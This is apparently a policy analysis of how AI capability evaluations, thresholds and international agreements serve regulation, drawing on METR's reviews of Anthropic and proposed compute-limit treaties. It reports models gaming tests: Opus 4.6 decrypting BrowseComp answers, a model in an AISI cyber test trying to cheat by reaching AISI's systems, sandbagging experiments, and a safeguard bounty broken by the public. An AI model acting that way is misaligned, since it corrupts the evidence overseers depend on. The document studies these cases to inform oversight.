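Artificial tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing. A regulator who saw only the evaluations would have thought the models handled warnings and restrictions worse than they did.

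Generous scoring has a similar effect on tests of ability. McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of a model's submissions was correct. Scores fell on most of the benchmarks when they counted only the first or the last submission. The drop was largest in medicine, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. An expert might recognise the good answer among several bad ones, but a novice trying to grow a pathogen probably wouldn't. Counting any success is much fairer for hacking because the feedback is immediate.

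A model can also get a high score by finding the official answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well models find obscure information online. In some cases, Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted the answers, so test awareness raised its score instead of lowering it.

AISI built a monitor to look for cheating in its capability tests, but says the monitor may miss some cases. In one cyber test, a set-up mistake made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. If it had found the answer that way, its score would have been poor evidence of the skill AISI meant to test, but the attempt was reason enough to worry about what the model might do elsewhere.

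## Can regulators and courts rely on evaluation results?

Courts often accept imperfect measurements. A driver can lose their licence because of a police breath test, even though every device has some error. The test works as evidence because two approved devices give nearly the same reading, laboratories have measured how far a reading can be off, the police are independent of the driver, and the driver could have looked up the limit beforehand. Tests of AI models do worse on all four counts. They are often good enough for choosing which models to examine further or for requiring precautions, but they are much weaker grounds for a fine or a ban.

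How much the quality of an evaluation matters depends on what the law punishes. Under the EU and state laws, a company mostly risks a fine for failing to test, report or keep its own promises. Officials can often prove these failures even if the evaluation measured the danger poorly. The quality of the evaluation matters much more when the company and the regulator disagree about what a model can do, or when officials want to take the model off the market.

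### Agreement between testers

Two competent testers can get very different scores from the same model, for example if they give it different amounts of computing time. They can also get different scores from the same answers, for example if they count refusals differently. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, on the assumption that the model could do what it declined to do.

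Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, refuses 30 and fails the other 30. It scores 70% under OpenAI's rule, which counts refusals as successes, 57% if refusals are excluded, and 40% if they count as failures. The model would exceed a 50% threshold under the first two rules but not the third. OpenAI's choice is a sensible precaution, and the company disclosed it. But a law that set a threshold score without specifying how to count refusals would let whoever ran the test decide the outcome.

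Regulators could fix much of this by publishing detailed instructions and having two laboratories follow them. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, emphasises repeatable tests in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Instructions help less when experts accept the same results but interpret them differently.

In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

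In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Neither side had made an arithmetical mistake. But if a legal duty began at exactly 2, Anthropic could have said it did not apply, and an evaluator with the same figures could reasonably have disagreed.

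### Error rates

American federal judges consider a method's known or potential error rate, among other factors, when they decide whether to admit scientific evidence. The Supreme Court told them to do so in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* in 1993. To measure an error rate, researchers need cases in which they already know the right answer. For example, a maker of breath-testing devices can test its devices on air that contains a known amount of alcohol.

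For most dangerous capabilities, evaluators have no set of models with known abilities to check their tests against. Nobody can collect 50 models that definitely could help start an epidemic and 50 that definitely could not. Researchers can sometimes train models to have a known property, as they did when they trained models to sandbag, but they studied too few models to estimate an error rate. Hacking is easier to test because a working attack proves that the model has the capability. False alarms should therefore be rare, and the main worry is that the tests will miss capabilities a model has.

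Suppose, though, that the error rates were known. Of 100 models, 10 are truly over a threshold. A test catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Over the threshold (10 models) | 8 | 2 |
| Under the threshold (90 models) | 9 | 81 |

The test flags 17 models, 9 of them wrongly, and misses 2. The chance that a flagged model is over the threshold is therefore 8/17, or about 47%. It is this low because harmless models are nine times as common as dangerous ones, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

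A regulator that uses the test for screening can tolerate these errors. It fully assesses 17 models instead of 100, and nine developers lose some time and money on unnecessary assessments. The two missed models are a problem, but the regulator has found the other eight and can keep looking for the two through incident reports and later tests.

A ban based on the same test would take nine harmless models off the market and leave two dangerous ones on it. A fine would also be hard to defend in court. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant must show that its claim is more likely than not to be true, and a 47% chance that a flagged model is dangerous falls short of that even if the company offers no evidence.

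How often a flag is right also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only one of the 100 models were over the threshold, a flag would be right about 7% of the time. If 50 were, it would be right 89% of the time. So a regulator has to guess how many models are dangerous before deciding how much to trust a flag, and that number is one of the things people disagree about most. Testing only the most advanced models should make flags more reliable if dangerous capabilities are more common among them.

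A second test would help too. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were unrelated, it would flag on average 6.4 of the 8 dangerous models and 0.9 of the 9 harmless ones. About 88% of the models flagged twice would be over the threshold, but counting only those models would miss 3.6 dangerous ones instead of 2. In practice, two similar tests often misclassify the same models. If a model has memorised the answers to a virology exam, a second exam drawn from the same textbooks may also overstate its ability, while a laboratory trial probably would not.

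A cautious and fair regulator would also require safeguards somewhat below the threshold, in case the test has missed something, but impose fines only somewhat above it. Police in England, for example, have traditionally not prosecuted drivers with less than 40 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath, although the legal limit is 35. An AI law could specify both a lower number for safeguards and a higher one for fines.

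### Who pays for uncertainty?

When the evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses. The EU puts this burden on developers whose models exceed its compute threshold. In California, the attorney general would have to prove that a developer violated its own framework, so inconclusive evidence would favor the developer.

The strength of proof that a law requires matters as much as who has to provide it. Take the earlier hypothetical in which safeguards cost $100 million and prevent $1 billion of expected harm if a model has the dangerous capability. If p is the probability that it does, the safeguards are worth their cost, in millions of dollars, when:

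1,000p > 100, or p > 10%

In the example of 100 models, a flagged model has a 47% chance of being over the threshold, and one that passes has a 2.4% chance (2 in 83). A 47% chance is too low to justify a fine but easily high enough to justify a precaution, so the regulator should require safeguards only for the flagged models.

A legislature could require safeguards unless the developer can show that its model very probably lacks the capability. The developer has the model, the records and the staff, so it can usually reduce the uncertainty more easily than anyone else. The rule would also give it less reason to run a careless test, because the safeguards would still be required if the result were unclear.

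Ruling out a capability is hard, especially for new biological weapons, so the presumption could turn into a fixed duty for every leading model. A small developer might also find it cheaper to install safeguards its model doesn't need than to prove that it doesn't need them. These results seem tolerable when the precautions are cheap or easy to reverse, but the state should have to prove its case before imposing fines or long bans.

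### METR's verdicts on Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how the same evidence could meet one standard and fail another. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026), METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the company's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well.

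They were much less impressed by the evidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This review would help Anthropic if a regulator had to prove that the risk was high, but it would defeat Anthropic's case if the company had to rule out a high risk. METR's main reason for agreeing will also weaken as models become more capable.

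Anthropic acknowledges some of these doubts in its August 2026 risk report. It lists as limitations that its models may have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, notes that the company raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that one of its automatic filters had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. An outside auditor who relied on the company's account during those months would have missed the gap too.

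In May, METR had reached a similarly mixed conclusion about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Opus 4.6 was too good for the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

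Later evidence persuaded METR, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. A court would have good reason to be wary of the survey too, since the people surveyed worked for the company whose model was in question. In both cases METR thought Anthropic was probably right, but partly for its own reasons. A state official who saw only the company's summary could not have been as confident in that conclusion.

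### Independence and access

Few organisations can run these evaluations. They include government bodies such as the UK's AISI, nonprofits such as METR, SecureBio and Apollo Research, and security companies such as Irregular. Most depend on developers for access to models.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company could leave the study without a public announcement. That probably made it easier to recruit them, but it would be a poor rule for a legal audit, because the companies with the most to hide would be the most likely to leave.

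Anthropic has since given independent evaluators much deeper access. On 15 October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that six METR researchers now have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic compares them to the inspectors regulators place inside large banks.

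Giving evaluators more access does not always give the public better evidence. METR saw a great deal of internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what had been redacted.

| METR's work at Anthropic | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
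|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| Assessment of research speed, November 2026 | The private risk report and extensive other data | Could redact, and removed most of the key evidence |
| Embedded team, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can see | No veto; can redact narrow categories set in advance |

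Anthropic said the November redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is legitimate, and especially awkward for people who worry that AI is already advancing too quickly. But a regulator could examine such evidence in confidence, and courts have procedures for keeping trade secrets out of public view.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders could then judge the evaluators as well as the developer, who would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack and admits that it fell short of this ideal because METR did not publish the prompts it used in its analysis.

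Some critics doubt that METR is independent at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to refuse the audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

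METR has publicly criticised Anthropic, which is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. The point about authority is harder to answer, because a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can choose whom to admit and when. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the UK's AISI access, days before its chief executive promised to embed outside evaluators.

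Very strict rules on independence could leave almost nobody to do the work, because people in this small field often move between policy research, government and AI companies. Singer, Bateman and colleagues list one co-author who has since joined Anthropic and another who now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' confidential summaries under SB 53. Dean Ball, who advised them and co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, has moved to OpenAI.

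The EU's AI Office is developing a way to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026 and published a report on the discussion in October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should know the relevant field, have the skills to test for systemic risks, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants liked the proposal overall but asked for clarification, including on how to score financial and managerial independence. The Office says its views may still change.

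Anthropic has similar criteria, including that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Shareholdings are easy to check, but friendships and the hope of a future job are much harder to score.

### Notice and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A company should be able to find out what the law requires before it acts. SB 53 complicates this because each large developer writes its own framework, and the state then holds the developer to it. Unclear wording in a framework can lead to disputes, as happened in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's new coding model.

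OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the company's High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI then released it without safeguards that the company's framework required. These were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. If the allegation is true, OpenAI broke SB 53 about a month after the law took effect.

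OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company conceded its framework's wording was "ambiguous". But it said the safeguards were needed only if a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

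The two readings require different evidence. On the Midas Project's reading, no further testing is needed, because OpenAI had already classified the model as High and the only remaining question is whether it added the safeguards. On OpenAI's reading, the case depends on long-range autonomy, which the company admits it has no definitive way to assess. It relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work.

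In court, the outcome could depend on who bears the burden of proof. The weakness of the tests would favour OpenAI if the attorney general had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but would count against the company if it had to show that the model didn't.

It is also unclear whether an ambiguous safety framework should be read against the developer that wrote it. Courts often read ambiguous contracts against the drafter, which would hurt OpenAI, but they also tend to read penalty laws narrowly, which would help it. A framework under SB 53 somewhat resembles both. If ambiguity protects the drafter, developers have a reason to write vague frameworks. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by amending its framework before the release, and the Midas Project argued that it should at least have clarified the rules by then.

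The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

Outsiders caught a similar problem at xAI before SB 53 took effect. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and then violated it by releasing Grok Code Fast 1. Another watchdog, AI Lab Watch, had pointed out the violation. Both cases came to light because the companies had published their promises.

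### Depending on the companies' definitions

Martino Lena argues that the EU's AI Office must enforce the law using definitions it has little control over. Providers largely decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they can present these decisions as purely technical. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies. Even if such a team saw every test result, it might have no agreed standard for judging whether the testing was adequate.

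Martino Lena wants the Office to publish a list of the points in a model's life cycle at which developers must make such judgements. One entry could be how to count refusals. Each provider would then record what it decided and why. The Office would not dictate the answers, but it could see which companies were outliers and challenge them. This would make results easier to compare, although a company could still give a well-written justification for a bad choice.

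Cotra is more pessimistic about checking claims about loss of control. She thinks companies' claims are currently too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, so it is premature to talk about auditing them. She would prefer outside investigators to spend more of their time producing new evidence. Her criticism applies less to hacking, where a company can make a precise claim that an outsider can test.

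Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend leaving the definitions to companies for now. Much of the technical expertise is inside the companies, so SB 53 lets them design their own practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check it. Legislators can use what they learn to write firmer rules. The group thinks California should eventually go beyond SB 53, and wants the state to strengthen its capacity for outside evaluation.

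The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives this defence some support. A small group with no special access used a published framework to identify a possible breach, and OpenAI had to explain in public how it interpreted its own rules. Legislators now know that a framework should state whether a safeguard applies only when both of two conditions are met.

Legislators need results that they can compare. In its report on a four-company pilot, METR called for clearer disclosure standards. For every test that bears on a threshold, California or the AI Office could require developers to report the number of attempts, the computing budget, how refusals were treated and the range of uncertainty. They could do this before deciding where the thresholds should be.

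## Which thresholds do proposed international agreements use?

Outside the EU, no international agreement yet ties a duty to a model's capabilities. Campaigners and researchers have proposed several agreements. Campaigns for "red lines" describe uses and capabilities they want to forbid, while the draft treaties that would stop developers from training dangerous models mostly limit compute.

### What governments have agreed

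At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards (*Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*, 2024). They also planned to define the capabilities that could create such risks, and gave two examples: giving meaningful help to non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or replicating without permission. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

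That summit took place in February 2025, and governments still have no shared thresholds. On 24 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to what the ministers described because it requires tiers for both of their examples, but it lets companies choose the levels.

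Companies have done more than governments to keep their promises. The day before the ministers' statement, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, they promised to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and not to develop or deploy a system if they could not reduce its risks enough. Many companies have since published safety frameworks, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the commitments leave the methods of assessing risk largely undefined, so two companies can keep the same promise with very different thresholds.

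In 2026 the United States and China agreed on steps that require no threshold. In September they decided to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, although neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). This limit on how governments use AI would apply to weak and strong models alike.

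Binding limits look much further away, because countries still disagree even about where to discuss AI. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)). On 25 November a UN committee approved a draft resolution that mainly affirmed the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the EU raised objections (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)).

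### Red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the UN in September 2025, urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it. With less than four weeks left, governments have not reached such an agreement.

The organisers define red lines as specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. They give examples but do not endorse any particular line. Some examples concern uses, such as letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and require no test of what a model can do. Others are capability thresholds, such as a ban on developing systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Another example combines the two and would forbid deploying a system that is more persuasive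 than human experts and is used to manipulate large populations.

The exact wording would matter a great deal. One example prohibits the "uncontrolled release" of agents that find and exploit unknown software flaws systematically faster than defenders can fix them. In September, OpenAI released Astra, which can find and exploit such flaws, with safeguards. Whether that release crossed this threshold depends on what "uncontrolled" means and on how quickly defenders fix flaws, which testing the model can't measure.

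The organisers leave these definitions to scientists and diplomats, which made the call easier to sign but postponed the hardest disagreements. At six workshops in five countries, participants kept naming the same six areas of concern: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This overlap is encouraging, but the Seoul ministers agreed on two of the six areas in 2024 and then failed to agree on threshold levels.

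### Limits on training compute

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold only under close oversight, including audits of the models and of the companies' security. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. The institutes would thus use the compute threshold to identify which projects to examine and the audits to decide whether those projects could continue, much as Koessler and colleagues recommend for national regulators.

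A stricter proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think that superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) could cause human extinction. In Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the rules depend on the size of the training run:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
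- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only approved methods.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no approval.

The ban would begin at a tenth of the EU's threshold and about a thousandth of the compute used to train today's leading models. Heron, the hypothetical model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, would be at 60 times the limit. The small student model trained on Heron's output, at 9 × 10^23 FLOP, would be just under the limit, but the inspectors could still refuse permission.

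Governments can't recall models that people have already downloaded, so Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models but limit further training of them to 10^23 FLOP. For Heron, that is one six-hundredth of the compute used in its original training. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting limits below current practice, since it required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

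The draft also sets a capability threshold by defining superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This resembles the EU's presumption, except that a mistake would block the model altogether.

### Why limit compute if the danger is a capability?

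Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities, but a ban on training has to apply before there is a model to test. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) adds that someone might steal a dangerous model once it exists.

Waiting would also make the treaty more intrusive. If a developer had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control everyone who ran it, as well as everyone who trained models. Scher and colleagues disagree here with Karnofsky, whose if-then argument depends on someone being able to recognise a dangerous capability before it does harm. They don't trust anyone to do that for superintelligence, so they would stop well short of the point where they expect danger.

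A numerical threshold also leaves less to argue about. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. If it had banned "dangerously large" tests instead, the two governments could have argued over whether each test qualified. A treaty against AI models that "meaningfully assist" weapon-makers would have the same problem.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, sees one large advantage in capability limits. Countries would never need to relax limits that described the danger accurately. But nobody has yet defined capability levels that developers couldn't get around, and countries would disagree about which economically valuable abilities should remain legal.

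Compute limits, on the other hand, weaken as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would fall below their ban after t years, where:

10^25 ÷ 3^t = 10^24

t = log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

After about 6.3 years, training the model would take less than 10^22 FLOP, and developers could do it without telling anyone. The treaty could lower its limits every year, but eventually they would cover ordinary home computers.

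For this reason the draft also restricts research into better AI algorithms. It acknowledges that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but treats it as the only way to make the compute limit last. It aims to keep the restrictions narrow, and estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. But no number separates forbidden research from permitted research, so the treaty would bring back many of the arguments over wording that a compute limit avoids.

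### Pacing the frontier

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The letter doesn't specify a capability threshold at which anyone should use these tools to slow development.

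OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face hack a week earlier. Sam Altman said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society can prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, had already proposed an international slowdown in a plan called *AI 2040: Plan A*. After the letter, it suggested ways for the United States to begin alone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, interpret pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. They describe four options, which they think are also promising for an international agreement:

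- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, enforced for example by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for serving outside users and 25% for safety work whose code and results the company publishes
- a rule that companies may automate AI research only with older models, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier
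- a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would estimate

Under the second option, a company would have 5% of its computing power left for everything else, including training better models. The government would measure models' capabilities, perhaps with a combined score like Epoch AI's index, and adjust the shares if progress was too fast or too slow. An imprecise score seems suitable for this, because an error would make a percentage slightly wrong instead of getting a harmless model banned. But progress could still speed up under a fixed share, because a company that doubles its computing power also doubles the amount it can use to train better models. The government would therefore have to keep adjusting the shares.

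Lifland and colleagues consider a risk limit the best option if regulators could carry it out well. Their example is an existential risk of less than 1% a month. For one company at that limit, the risk over a year would be:

1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11%

If five companies each ran that risk independently, the combined risk would be about 45%. The figure is only an illustration, but a real limit would have to be far lower, and assessors would find such small risks even harder to estimate. Lifland and colleagues concede that the option is vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government because these estimates are subjective.

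| Proposal | What it measures | What happens at the threshold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Uses and abilities, at levels still to be agreed | Prohibition | States, with national regulators and an international inspection body |
| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Training compute, then audit results | Oversight, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | A network of AI safety institutes |
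| Scher and colleagues | Training compute | Approval at the lower limit, prohibition at the higher one | The United States and China, each with a veto |
| Lifland and colleagues | Shares of computing power, age of models, or estimated risk | Limits on research and training | The government, with outside auditors |

### Changing or ending an agreement

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of a technical body could change the compute limits immediately if delay would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a years-long record of solving AI alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They think meeting these conditions could take decades.

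Finke examines how such an agreement should end. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties in the survey sets conditions for declaring the problem solved and ending the treaty. Most deal instead with countries that want to leave early. For example, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many other members still don't recognise that withdrawal.

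Finke grades possible conditions for relaxing a compute limit on four criteria. Accuracy is how well the condition tracks whether the danger has passed, and sovereignty is how much freedom it leaves each country. The table includes four of the conditions:

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period ends | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Safety research and society's preparations have advanced enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
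| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Countries create a joint AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |

An incident-free period is easy to understand, but it provides little evidence about the more powerful models developers would train next. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident deliberately.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke bases this on the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which countries agreed to research the problem before committing to specific measures. For AI, however, Finke would impose the limits at the start and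 leave only the conditions for raising them until later.

A country could also withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke bases this period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members would have time to leave before that country caught up.

The two plans differ in what happens when the parties disagree. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the existing limit stays, so a country that benefits from holding back its rival can refuse every increase. Under Finke's plan, the agreement expires unless the parties extend it, so a country that wants to resume training can reject every proposed condition until the agreement expires. Finke suggests letting a subset of the members approve the conditions, but the United States and China would probably both insist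 on being in that subset.

Both plans still require governments to evaluate models. A compute limit lets them act before they have a reliable test, but they will need one to decide when to lift the limit. Finke describes an experiment that shows how hard reliable testing could be. Testers with a financial incentive spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from an AI system, and none of them succeeded in all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. If a treaty had let countries relax the limit based on the first result, they might have done so a week before learning that the safeguards didn't work.

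### China's position

China attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul but did not join their statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Its official statements in 2026 have supported international cooperation but have not committed China to a capability threshold. In its account of the September summit in Washington, as Wu reports it, the Foreign Ministry mentions the incident channel and a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI.

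China is also building its own international institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it mainly as a way to deepen cooperation on innovation, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The same month, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. This pooling could eventually matter more for thresholds than the new institution, because countries need a common test to apply a common threshold.

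Chinese researchers have proposed more specific thresholds than their government has. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model crosses a red line, which marks an intolerable risk, the developer should suspend development or deployment. The arrangement resembles the buffer Karnofsky recommends and the early-warning thresholds Google uses.

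Several Chinese institutions have also signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, including Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists issued a joint statement in Beijing calling for limits on AI that can replicate or improve itself without human approval. Experts in the two countries already describe some of the same dangers in similar terms. That would help negotiators, but it doesn't show that either government would accept a limit on its own companies.

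### Lost benefits, defection and uncertain tests

A strict limit would prevent much good as well as harm. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up useful capabilities and would impose costs on industry. They would let people keep using existing models, and would allow exceptions for safe applications such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Their main reply is that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these losses. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million has little reason to accept the limit, and would probably prefer an if-then rule.

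The agreement could also give governments too much power, since it would require them to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that without the agreement, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. Comparing these two risks is fair only for those who think superintelligence is coming soon.

A country might also cheat or leave the agreement. Each company or country would like to continue while its rivals slow down, and fears that they won't slow down if it does. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up, so Scher and colleagues want the agreement to cover the whole world.

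Belfield would let only countries with certified AI rules import advanced chips, as an incentive to join. At many stages of chip production, only one to three companies supply the world. The incentive would work much better on small countries than on China, which makes some of its own chips. Lifland and colleagues argue that a slowdown in the US alone would also slow China, because Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal American algorithms. This effect would shrink as Chinese developers came to depend less on American work.

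Governments may be most reluctant to agree to stop based on an uncertain test. Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether AI had doubled Anthropic's research speed, even though they had the same figures and good relations. American and Chinese officials would lack both, and the side that lost the dispute might give up a military advantage. A compute limit avoids such disputes at the start of an agreement, but they would return when one side wanted to raise the limit.

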